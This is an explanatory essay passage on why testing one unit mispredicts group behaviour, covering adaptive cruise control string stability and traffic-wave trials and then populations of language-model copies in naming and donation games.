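Even with radio, a platoon becomes unstable if the cars drive too close together. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulated a platoon on US06, a standard test cycle with aggressive driving. Fluctuations grew down the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, and the platoon was string stable only above about 0.4 seconds.

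A mixed-population test would also be misleading about these cars, but it would understate their benefit. A cooperative car can't use its radio behind a car that sends no data, so a single one in ordinary traffic would perform about as well as an ordinary ACC car. It does better only when the car ahead has a compatible radio, which becomes likely once many cars have one. A company that judged the technology by a small trial on public roads could drop it because the trial showed no benefit. Korbmacher and colleagues are unsure whether the technology will be widely used in the near future, and they recommend improving ordinary ACC in the meantime.

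### What standards and approval rules ask for

After the Hungarian tests, the Joint Research Centre team proposed requirements that would make ACC string stable. Official rules have moved only partway toward such requirements.

ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC performance and test procedures, recommends keeping a constant time gap, which Korbmacher and colleagues give as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. With the reaction strengths in the table above, every car would be string unstable anywhere in that range. The draft due to replace the 2018 edition is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*. Its abstract lists control strategy, minimum functions, the driver interface, reactions to failure and performance tests, but does not mention string stability.

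UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without commands from the driver. Under the original text, available in the legal database Lexploria, a car that has come too close to the one ahead must restore its distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking. That paragraph doesn't limit how much the car may amplify a slowdown. When an expert group later worked on extending the regulation to higher speeds, its topics included smooth driving that "avoids inducing string instability in traffic", according to a UN meeting report on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs.

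UN Regulation 171 has the clearest wording. It covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver stays responsible, and its original version entered into force in September 2024. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), since adopted, requires a car whose following distance has been disrupted to restore it without harsh braking and with "strategies aiming to address significant string instability". This requirement applies only to systems that start manoeuvres themselves or let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a reminder. Plain ACC does not steer, so the regulation does not cover it.

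The amendment does not define significant instability or set a maximum gain. The Spanish version published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) leaves out the word "strategies", which makes gentle braking seem to be the remedy. Gentle braking alone does not make a platoon stable, and the seven cars of 2018 were unstable largely because they reacted so mildly.

The preceding paragraph of the amendment calls for "stable, low-amplitude dynamics" in traffic, but a manufacturer demonstrates this by avoiding a collision when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, and when the vehicle ahead slows down. A string-unstable car can pass all three tests, because it may slow more than its leader and still keep a safe distance. But the third test already puts the car behind a braking leader, much as Gunter and colleagues did. If a few slower changes of speed were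 added, an examiner could estimate the car's gain from the recorded speeds without a platoon.

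## Mixed traffic from one automated car to a road full of them

Gunter and colleagues tested cruise control systems that amplify slowdowns, but engineers can also design a car to damp them. One such car among many human drivers has calmed traffic on a test track and a single wave on a motorway. These cars made up at most about 5% of the traffic in both field tests. Only models cover higher shares, and their results depend heavily on whether the human drivers damp or amplify waves.

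### One controlled car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama and colleagues' experiment with one change. They put 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m ring and waited for the drivers to produce a stop-and-go wave, which took less than three minutes each time. Then one car switched to a different way of driving. The other drivers had instructions to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves.

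The best run used a program that holds a set speed while the gap ahead is long enough and slows towards the speed of the car in front when it is not. When the car in front speeds up, the controlled car lets the gap grow, so it can brake less when the car in front brakes. With the set speed at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic, the wave almost disappeared. Fuel use across all the cars fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km, and hard braking fell from 8.58 events per car per kilometre to 0.12.

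| How the controlled car drove | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program holding a set speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained person holding a set speed | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Program tracking its own average speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These figures compare traffic with a wave to the best period under control, and each row comes from a single run, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. But the trained driver's result suggests that the benefit comes from the response rule and does not require automation.

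The set speed had to suit the traffic. When the team raised it to 8 m/s, the wave came back because the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and having to slow down. The wave weakened again at 7.5 m/s and returned after the car went back to ordinary human driving.

A ring also makes the task easier than a motorway does, because nobody can cut into the gap and the wave passes the controlled car on every lap. On an open road, a wave that regrows behind the controlled car never meets it again.

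### A hundred cars on a motorway

Several of the same researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) reports that the project's general goal was to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient.

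*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system worked. A central server combined commercial traffic data with reports from 100 specially equipped cars and sent the cars target speeds. Software in each car then controlled its speed, taking account of the car ahead, mostly by changing the settings of the car's own ACC. Hired drivers took the cars through the morning rush hour, and 276 roadside cameras recorded all traffic on a four-mile stretch. Even with 100 equipped cars, they made up only around 2% of local traffic or a little more, according to the abstract of the project's final report, *CIRCLES*.

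The equipped cars did not remove every wave, and the team had not expected so few cars to do so. Lee and colleagues report first observations from two days, not an overall fuel saving. On 16 November the controllers were active 38% of the time, and an area of very high fuel use coincided with a group of equipped cars whose controllers were all off. On 17 November the controllers were active 78% of the time, and no area of very high fuel use of similar size appeared. In one wave on the first day, two cars with active controllers damped the oscillation, it grew again while four with inactive controllers drove through it, and several with active controllers then damped it again.

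One would expect this pattern if the controllers work, but it is weak evidence that they do. Traffic differs from day to day, and heavy stop-and-go traffic may also have turned controllers off, since at least some could switch off after a close cut-in or when the car ahead braked very hard.

The clearest measurement comes from one controlled car in one traffic wave. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, compared the traffic ahead of a controlled Toyota with the traffic behind it in the same lane. Speed variance was 52% lower over the 400 m behind the car than over the 1,400 m ahead. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed through the same stretch without weakening.

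The effect faded with distance. Oscillations reappeared about 600 m behind the Toyota, and over the full 1,400 m behind it the variance was 5% higher than ahead. If each car in dense traffic takes up 25 m of lane, one controlled car every 600 m would be one in 24, or about 4%. This is a rough guess from a single wave, but it suggests the trial had too few controlled cars to keep the traffic smooth throughout.

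### From a few such cars to all of them

Neither field test put many cars running the same control program in a long line, and the programs work partly because of the human drivers around them. Stern and colleagues' self-averaging program sets a target speed equal to the car's average over the past 38 seconds, plus up to 1 m/s when the gap ahead is longer than 7 m. Among human drivers, that average reflects the speed of the traffic. If every car on a ring ran this program with gaps of 8 m, each would target a speed slightly above its own average, and the gaps would not close because the car ahead would be doing the same.

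Under the published formula, all the cars on the ring would speed up by about half a kilometre per hour every minute, while still 8 m apart, until something outside the formula stopped them. The researchers designed the program for a single car among human drivers and did not propose filling a road with it, but even a perfect result on their ring would not have revealed this problem.

The Nashville cars all got their targets from a server that used commercial traffic data about three minutes old. An outdated target does little harm when 2% of cars follow it. If every car did, all the traffic on a stretch could slow down for a wave that had already moved on, much as drivers react to outdated travel times in Krall and colleagues' model. But each equipped car also reported its speed every second with almost no delay, so the information would improve as the share of equipped cars rose. The trial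 cannot show which effect would be larger.

Simulations have tested somewhat higher shares of automated cars. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lane of 200 cars, with speeds recorded on the Nashville motorway replayed at its head. The simulated human drivers amplified stop-and-go waves when traffic moved slower than 18 m/s (65 km/h). The automated cars used a neural network trained by trial and error and rewarded for low fuel use in its own car and the 24 cars behind it. With 4% of the cars automated, fuel savings exceeded 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves.

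With 10% of cars controlled, most of the waves disappeared, but fewer cars got through because the controlled cars left longer gaps. When the team added lane changes at the 4% share, human drivers filled the gaps, which improved the flow but weakened the smoothing. Damping waves therefore takes extra road space, but the amount is small when only a few cars do it.

At 20 m/s, the program may let the gap grow to 120 m before it has to accelerate. If every car kept a gap that long, a lane would carry fewer than 600 cars an hour, compared with about 1,600 at a time gap of 1.5 seconds plus a standstill gap of 10 m. A line of copies would probably not always leave such long gaps, since there would be fewer waves to absorb. But the network trained with only human drivers behind it, so the results at 4% can't tell us how it would behave behind another copy.

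### The break-even share

A short calculation shows how a change in share can reverse the effect on traffic. Consider speed fluctuations with a single period, so that each type of car has one gain. Suppose the automated cars have a gain of 1.12, like the unstable example controller at its worst period, and the human drivers have a gain of 0.90. Every car multiplies the fluctuation by its own gain. After n cars, of which a share p are automated, the fluctuation has changed by a factor of

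1.12^(p·n) × 0.90^((1 − p)·n)

| Share of automated cars | Size after 20 cars | Size after 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 13 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 9,400 |
| 100% | 9.6 | 84,000 |

The largest numbers correspond to a jam. The fluctuation keeps its size when the two effects cancel, which happens when p × ln 1.12 + (1 − p) × ln 0.90 = 0. The break-even share of automated cars is therefore 48%, whatever the length of the line. The change around that share is more abrupt in a longer line. Going from 40% to 60% automated cars raises the size of the fluctuation from 0.70 to 1.7 in a line of 20, but from 0.17 to 13 in a line of 100.

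Suppose a tester measures lines of 20 cars, first with no automated cars and then with 10%. The size of the fluctuation rises from 0.12 to 0.19. A straight line through these two points predicts 0.79 at full adoption, so the tester would conclude that even a road full of automated cars damps disturbances. The true figure is 9.6. A tester who knows that gains multiply would fit the line to the logarithms instead and get the right answer from the same two measurements, at least for small fluctuations with a single period.

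In this model, the order of the cars does not change the size of the fluctuation that reaches the last car, but it does change how large the fluctuation gets along the way. It never exceeds 1.12 times its original size if automated and human-driven cars alternate, but if ten automated cars drive in a row, it grows to 3.1 times that size before the ten human drivers behind them reduce it again. Real cars could reach their braking limits inside such a group, even on a road where the average share of automated cars is harmless.

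The break-even point exists only because the humans in the example damp the fluctuation. With a human gain of 1.05, the fluctuation grows at every share of automated cars, to 2.7 times its original size with none and 9.6 times with only automated cars. With a human gain of 1.15, it grows 16-fold among humans alone, so each automated car reduces the growth, but no share makes the line stable. A trial in that traffic would correctly show that automated cars help, but not whether a line of only automated cars is safe.

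There is field evidence for both kinds of human driver. People mostly damped fluctuations on the Swedish test road but created jams on tightly packed rings. The same automated car could therefore have a break-even share in light traffic but not in dense traffic.

### The minimum share that stabilises traffic

The same arithmetic gives the minimum share of automated cars needed when they damp waves that human drivers amplify. If the gains in the example are swapped, so that humans have a gain of 1.12 and automated cars 0.90, at least 52% of the cars must be automated. If the automated cars have a gain of 0.5 instead, the minimum falls to 14%. On a ring of 21 cars, a single automated car would need a gain of about 0.10 to compensate for 20 such drivers.

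Real disturbances mix many periods, and the line has to damp them all. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, derive the general condition for a long line of identical humans and identical automated cars. If F is the humans' gain and G the automated cars' gain at a given frequency, then at every frequency

(1 − p) × ln F + p × ln G ≤ 0

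The automated car must be string stable, because an unstable one amplifies the slowest fluctuations, which human drivers also amplify. The minimum share of automated cars is then 1/(1 + J), where J is the smallest value of −ln G / ln F over all frequencies that human drivers amplify. This share depends on the frequency at which the automated cars damp least relative to how much human drivers amplify, which may not be the frequency human drivers amplify most.

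Suppose the human drivers behave like the unstable example controller, with k1 and k2 at 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. An automated car with the same time gap that responds five times as strongly to differences in speed from the car ahead (k2 = 1) is string stable, and the formula gives a minimum share of automated cars of about 52%. If the automated cars also double their time gap to 3 seconds, the minimum falls to about 27%. But the average time gap over all cars rises from 1.5 to 1.9 seconds, which reduces the road's capacity.

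In earlier theory, a single automated car could stabilise any number of human drivers under ideal conditions, provided that its reactions could be arbitrarily strong. Bahavarnia and Taha show that when the control settings have realistic limits, a given number of automated cars can stabilise only a limited number of human drivers. In their simulations, wider limits lower the minimum share of automated cars needed for stability, but the traffic takes longer to settle.

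The follow-up study *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) allows for differences between human drivers and checks directly whether any disturbance on a ring keeps growing. This more exact test lowers the required share of automated cars by 17% compared with the earlier method. This reduction may not carry over to a long motorway, because the earlier method overstates the requirement mainly on rings with few cars and becomes exact as the number of cars grows very large.

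Using as few automated cars as possible also makes the traffic fragile. In one simulation, the new method cut the share of automated cars by 62%, but cars then strayed 28% further from their proper positions, and the traffic could tolerate 92% less error in the model before becoming unstable. Real drivers differ from any model of them, so traffic that is stable in the model with so few automated cars may be unstable on real roads.

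These cars face a harder test in mixed traffic than in traffic made up entirely of cars like them. A trial in which they make up 5% of traffic might show that waves still grow, though more slowly, and lead a tester to reject a car that would work well at 60%.

### Jam density and sensitivity to the mix

The calculations so far concern small fluctuations in a line of cars. Jerath and Brennan (2010), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, instead model the density above which jams form on their own in traffic on a ring. They treat a jam as a cluster that cars join at the back and leave at the front, and calculate the average cluster size at which cars join and leave at the same rate. Their model is a mean-field approximation, meaning that each participant reacts to the population average instead of to particular others.

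Cars leave the jam at a constant rate, but the rate at which they join depends on how they brake. Jerath and Brennan set the sensitivity parameter in the braking rule to 0.4 for human drivers and 0.7 for ACC. Suppose a car approaches a stationary jam at 25 m/s and starts to brake 100 m away. Halfway there, ignoring reaction delay, a human driver has slowed to 19 m/s and an ACC car to 15 m/s. The ACC car takes longer to arrive, which gives the cars at the front more time to leave. The model therefore predicts that as the share of ACC rises, jams form only at higher densities, so the road can carry more traffic.

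This gain comes mostly at high shares of ACC cars. Adding a few ACC cars to traffic that is nearly all human-driven hardly changes the critical density. Traffic is up to 10 times as sensitive to a change in the mix when nearly every car has ACC, and replacing a few of those cars with human-driven ones lowers the critical density sharply. A trial at a low share would miss this sensitivity and most of the gain.

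In this model, more adaptive cruise control (ACC) makes jams less likely at any fixed traffic density. But if traffic grows to fill the extra capacity and a few percent of the cars then return to human control, for example because their ACC shuts off at low speed, the critical density can fall below the actual density and a jam forms.

These predictions rest on an assumed sensitivity for ACC. Jerath and Brennan chose 0.7 because it makes the equations solvable by hand. This is slightly above the range they had calculated for comfortable braking, 0.4 to 0.65. Their human-only model agreed reasonably well with data from German motorways, but they checked the mixed case only against a simulation of the same model. The seven commercial systems that Gunter and colleagues tested reacted mildly. If a real system is less sensitive than a human driver, the same model should predict that more ACC lowers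 the critical density.

A later study, *Understanding Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles and Its Traffic-level Impact* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), fitted a flexible car-following model to recorded drives, including drives with commercial ACC, then simulated platoons with different shares of ACC. It measured hysteresis, in which flow and density follow a different path as traffic recovers from a slowdown than they did as it slowed. With more ACC, hysteresis shrank at medium and high speeds but grew at low speeds. The mixed platoons also lost less throughput after a disturbance than platoons of human drivers did.

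This is consistent with the finding that the commercial systems are string unstable, because hysteresis and gain are different properties, and an ACC car that amplifies a slowdown can still do better than the human driver it replaces. Zhong and colleagues found that ACC behaviour also varied between manufacturers, engine modes and speed ranges, and they expect the specific results to change as the technology develops. If the pattern at different speeds is real, a trial in fast-moving traffic could show that more ACC helps, even though it makes matters worse in the slow, dense traffic where stop-and-go waves are most common.

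## Language models that settle on a shared word

Researchers can predict how a whole line of cars will behave from one car because its cruise controller follows a short formula. Nobody can write such a formula for a language model, whose answer may depend on anything in its prompt. But in a small enough game, researchers can list every situation the model can face and measure its response to each. They have done this for the naming game and compared one model's responses with the behavior of populations of thousands of copies.

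### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group comes to share a convention, such as a word or a greeting, when nobody is in charge. In the version with two words, a program draws two agents at random, and each picks a word without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what its partner picked and stores the encounter in its memory, which holds only the last five. The program repeats this process until nearly all encounters end in a match. In a group of N agents, N encounters make up one round.

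When language models play, each agent receives the rules and its remembered encounters as text and answers with a word. The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the agent must choose for Player 1 so as to maximise that player's own points. The prompt does not mention a population or that the partner changes. The payoffs reward agreement within a pair, but no agent has any reason to aim for agreement across the group.

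### Groups with a preference that their members lack

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, were the first to have language models play this game. Each group had 24 copies of one model, which chose from ten letters. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. The groups settled on a shared letter with every model, and did so within 15 rounds with all but the oldest. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Although no letter was better than another, groups settled on some far more often, and which ones differed between models.

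Sometimes the copies preferred those letters from the start. When the whole alphabet was available, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups. But Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with only Q and M. In all four models, agents with an empty memory picked the two letters about equally often, yet the groups still settled on M more often than on Q.

The preference for M came from how the agents responded to their first few encounters. In its first encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The second encounter was about even too. By the third, averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of M had risen to 56.3%. The table compares the agent's responses to the same history with the two letters swapped:

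| The agent's last two encounters | Picks M when "this letter" is M | Picks Q when "this letter" is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, and the latest partner used this letter | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match on the other letter, then a mismatch with a partner who used this letter | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match on this letter | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches on this letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

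An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. Most of the difference comes from the first row. After two failures, the agent is much more likely to switch to M than to Q. An agent with an empty memory has not failed yet, so a tester cannot detect this difference by asking for its first choice, even repeatedly.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating what their training data contain about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most could identify a coordination game and recommend repeating a word after a match. Ashery and colleagues (2025) replied that this advice would keep a population divided if agents followed it rigidly, since different pairs start by matching on different words. Knowing the game also does not explain why one model's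 groups favour one letter and another model's groups a different one. The dispute matters more for social science than for safety testing. A deployed model has the same training data as the tested one, so testers still need to measure a response even if the model learned it from published studies.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

Much the same team then studied how the outcome depends on group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as man and woman or short and tall. Every population consisted of copies of a single model. For each model and word pair, they compared what an agent chose when its memory was empty with the outcome of 1,000 simulated games among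 24 copies.

The group's choice could differ from its members' first choices in three ways:

- Some groups amplified a preference. Llama and GPT agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" on their own, and their groups favoured it more strongly.
- Some groups created a preference. Between "White" and "African", single agents of both models were neutral, but their groups favoured "African".
- Some groups reversed a preference. Single agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay".

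Earlier versions of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produce only the amplification. The other two effects require agents whose preference changes with their memory. The word a group settles on also depends on the model. When tested alone, agents from all four models had nearly the same slight preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his". Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, also found that agents triaging security alerts made nearly identical judgements in isolation but diverged when they interacted, even with no adversary in the population.

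Small groups did not reliably predict how large ones would behave. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a tester with five copies would have missed it. GPT groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of games with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A tester who ran ten copies a few times would probably see groups settle on each word and conclude that the outcome was open.

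For every model and word pair, one of the words won more often as the group grew, until above some threshold it won every game that ended in agreement. For Llama with "short" and "tall", this happened with only two agents. For Qwen with "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000. An agent's first choice doesn't indicate where the threshold lies. Qwen agents were neutral on all eleven pairs, but their groups of intermediate size favoured one word strongly in some pairs and weakly in others.

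Larger groups of Llama agents also had more trouble agreeing on a word in two cases, "old" versus "young" and "less" versus "more". Small groups agreed, but beyond a certain size more and more games ended without agreement. This resembles the ring of cars in which five identical cars settle down and six do not. A test with only a few copies would have missed that a large population would remain a shifting mixture of both words.

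### Reading the response rule of a language model

Flint and colleagues measured the model's response rule once and simulated the populations from it, because running thousands of language models for hundreds of rounds would have cost too much.

With two words to choose from, an encounter can leave four possible records in an agent's memory, because the agent and its partner each use one of the two words. A memory of up to five encounters can therefore be in 1,365 states (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024), counting the empty one. The team wrote a prompt for each state and gave it to the model.

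A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each is to come next. The prompt required the answer in a fixed format with the chosen word first and the reasons after it, so the team knew exactly where the choice would appear. They read the scores at that point, kept those of the two permitted words and converted them into probabilities:

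probability of word 1 = exp(w1/T) / (exp(w1/T) + exp(w2/T))

w1 and w2 are the two scores, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If the first word's score is higher by 1, the model picks that word 88% of the time at the team's temperature of 0.5 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. The response rule is therefore specific to the model, its settings and its prompt. Flint and colleagues found the same kinds of group behaviour at other temperatures, but a tester who needs to know which word will win should measure the rule at the deployment settings.

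The 1,365 probabilities form a table. In a simulation, each agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability, without calling the language model again. This is fast enough to simulate very large groups. In the university's announcement of the study, Quadir gives the range as two agents to a million.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe two checks of this shortcut in their preprint. First, they had Phi-4 choose between "his" and "her" 1,000 times in each of the 64 possible states of a full three-encounter memory. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% significance level. Second, they ran groups of real language models at several group sizes, using two word pairs with Phi and one with Llama, and the results closely matched the simulations.

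That is good evidence for the method in small groups, though the second check was coarse. It used 50 real games with Phi and 20 with Llama at each group size. If a word's true chance of winning is near one half, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 games and 22 with 20. The thresholds in the thousands come from simulation alone. An error in the table too small to notice among 20 agents could shift those thresholds, or change the winner where the two words are closely matched.

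The team could therefore predict the group's behavior from a single agent, provided they measured that agent in every state it could reach. This measurement plays the same role as a car's gain. Asking an agent once with an empty memory is like testing a car behind a leader that drives at constant speed.

### Why a large group always picks the same word

To explain why chance disappears in large groups, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which tracks only x_k, the fraction of the population whose memory is in state k:

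dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i · x_j · P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, and it follows directly from the table. The sum counts the agents that have memory k after an encounter, and −x_k subtracts those that had it before, because every encounter updates the memory. The product x_i · x_j is valid if partners meet at random.

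The population stops changing if every agent remembers five matches on the same word, provided that an agent with this memory always repeats the word. There are two such states, one for each word. A state is stable if a few agents with different memories rejoin the agreement, and unstable if their number grows.

A smaller game, made up for illustration, shows how two stable states compete. Suppose each agent remembers only the words of its last three partners. If none of them used M, it never picks M. If one did, it picks M 25% of the time, if two did, 95% of the time, and if all three did, always. With an empty memory, it picks either word with equal probability. If a share x of a large population used M in one round, the share in the next round is

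0.25 · 3x(1 − x)² + 0.95 · 3x²(1 − x) + x³

From a start of 50%, the share of agents using M rises to 58%, 67%, 78%, 88%, 96% and 99% in the next six rounds. Yet a population that already agrees on Q keeps using Q, even if a few agents pick M by mistake. The population moves towards M if the share starts above about 23%, and towards Q if it starts below that. The starting points that lead to a state form its basin of attraction, and the basin of M is more than three times as wide as that of Q.

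In a large population with empty memories, almost exactly half the agents pick M first, so M always wins. The probability that a group starts on the other side of the line by chance is about 19% for five agents, 5.5% for ten, and less than one in ten million for 100. Chance in later encounters can also move a small group across it. The agents' response rule makes a large group almost certain to settle on M, even though each agent is exactly neutral when asked alone.

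Flint and colleagues calculate that most combinations of model and word pair have either two stable states, as in this example, or one stable and one unstable state. According to the values in their preprint, Llama's agreement on "straight" is unstable, so "gay" would spread even in a population that had already agreed on "straight". For GPT, both agreements are stable, so a population that already used "straight" would keep it, although a new population ends up with "gay". As *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes, populations above the threshold never reach the second equilibrium from the same starting conditions. Even a test with thousands of copies would miss that equilibrium if every run began with empty memories.

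Ashery and colleagues had already seen an unstable convention in direct runs. They started groups of Llama 3.1 agents in full agreement on the weaker of two letters, and the groups switched to the stronger one without outside influence.

The mean-field model also explains why some large Llama groups never agree. With "less" and "more", both states of full agreement are unstable, so the population moves away from both. With "old" and "young", one is unstable and the other is on the border of stability. Small groups can still agree because chance fluctuations bring them to one word before the instability has much effect.

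### Who meets whom

In the mean-field model, any agent can meet any other, but real agents may deal mostly with a few partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) applied the same response rules to 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where agents met only their neighbours.

In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most games on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of games with 1,000 agents and in all games with larger populations. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of games with 1,000 agents and all games with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" switched in a similar way. The response rule was identical in both settings, so a tester who has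 measured it perfectly but doesn't know who interacts with whom may still predict the wrong word.

Agreement took up to 12 times as long on sparse networks, but these networks also allowed Llama groups to agree on one of the two pairs that large groups could not settle when partners met at random. This happened only when agents kept the same neighbours, which makes neighbours' memories more alike than the mean-field model assumes.

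How an agent responds to its neighbors can depend on its position in the network. In Baumann and Starnini (2026), *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, copies of a small open model decided whether to share a political post after being told how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, an agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, an agent shared it 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post.

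Baumann and Starnini measured this response separately for agents with different numbers of contacts and used it to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents. These predictions matched the full simulations well, but predictions that averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts could fail badly. On a sparse network, agents with one sharer among three contacts shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time, but the averaged response was 45%. Predictions based on the averaged response missed a cascade that grew from under 2% of the agents to about 73%.

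These agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so an accurate table was bound to predict the group's behavior. The experiment is more useful as a warning about incomplete tables. If an agent responds to something the tester did not vary, its average response can be correct while the prediction for the group is still wrong.

### What the game leaves out

The naming game suits this method unusually well because it has few states. With the ten letters of Ashery and colleagues' first experiment, an encounter could leave 100 different records instead of four, and a memory of five encounters would have about ten billion possible states. Agents that exchange free text have far more. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that grew stronger with group size, but the team has not yet tested whether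 reversals also occur in this version.

Reasoning before the answer would also complicate the measurement. The prompt made the models choose first, so the team could read the probabilities directly. An agent that reasons first may choose differently on different attempts, so a tester would have to sample it many times. Sampling each of the 1,365 states a thousand times would require about 1.4 million answers for one model and one pair of words. All four models are also well behind those in use in late 2026, and they differed so much from one another that their particular preferences are unlikely to carry over to newer models.

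The rules reward matching, so some agreement is likely. The surprising results are which word wins and how that depends on size. Neither word is correct, so nothing outside the game corrects the agents' choice. In a task with strong evidence for one option, small differences in how a model responds to its partners would probably matter less.

A shared preference for one word, such as "her" over "his" in a game with no other content, is not harmful in itself either. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what their group settles on, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values. The study shows that interaction can produce a preference that nobody would find by testing the model alone, but it does not show whether this happens in decisions about loans or medical care.

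No humans took part in any of the games either, and only the number of agents changed, so the results don't show how a group would behave as agents gradually replaced people. Two other studies suggest that the transition may not be smooth. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people and copies of GPT-5 played 50 rounds of a description game in pairs. Pairs of people and pairs of copies formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. A tester who paired the model only with humans would have underestimated how readily its copies agree with each other.

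*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of agents in groups that repeatedly described things to one another. Consensus did not rise or fall steadily as the share of agents grew. People at first resisted expressions they took to be AI-generated, then increasingly adopted them as the agents' wording came closer to the group's own. A few measurements at low agent shares would therefore be a poor guide to consensus at higher shares, because people respond differently as agents become more common.

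## Copies of one language model sharing resources

Copies of one model playing the naming game all gain by settling on the same word. Sharing a resource is harder, because each agent does better by taking more, even though the group does better if everyone takes less. A model that is generous in a single encounter may therefore fail to sustain cooperation in a population of its copies.

### Generosity over ten generations

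In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 copies of a model play a donation game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, a program pairs the agents at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor may give away any part of its holdings, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles each round for 12 rounds. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor, and the donor can gain only a reputation by giving. Each donor learns what share of its holdings the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given away in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

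Before the first round, every agent writes a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six richest agents stay, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This repeats for ten generations, much as users might replace assistants that do badly with ones modelled on those that do well.

Small differences in generosity compound over the rounds. If all donors give 44% each time, the average final balance is about 240 units, but at 54% it is about 550. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units, and if every donor gives everything, the average is 30,720.

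Vallinder and Hughes tested three models that are now old, running each five times. On average, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over the generations, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed, and those of GPT-4o became less generous. In each model's best run, the first Claude agents were not much more generous than the first Gemini agents, so the two models would have scored similarly on a test of single donations.

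Populations of the same model also diverged. Cooperation took hold in three of the five Claude runs, where the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources. In the other two, it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to confirm this, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would be the three most generous one time in ten.

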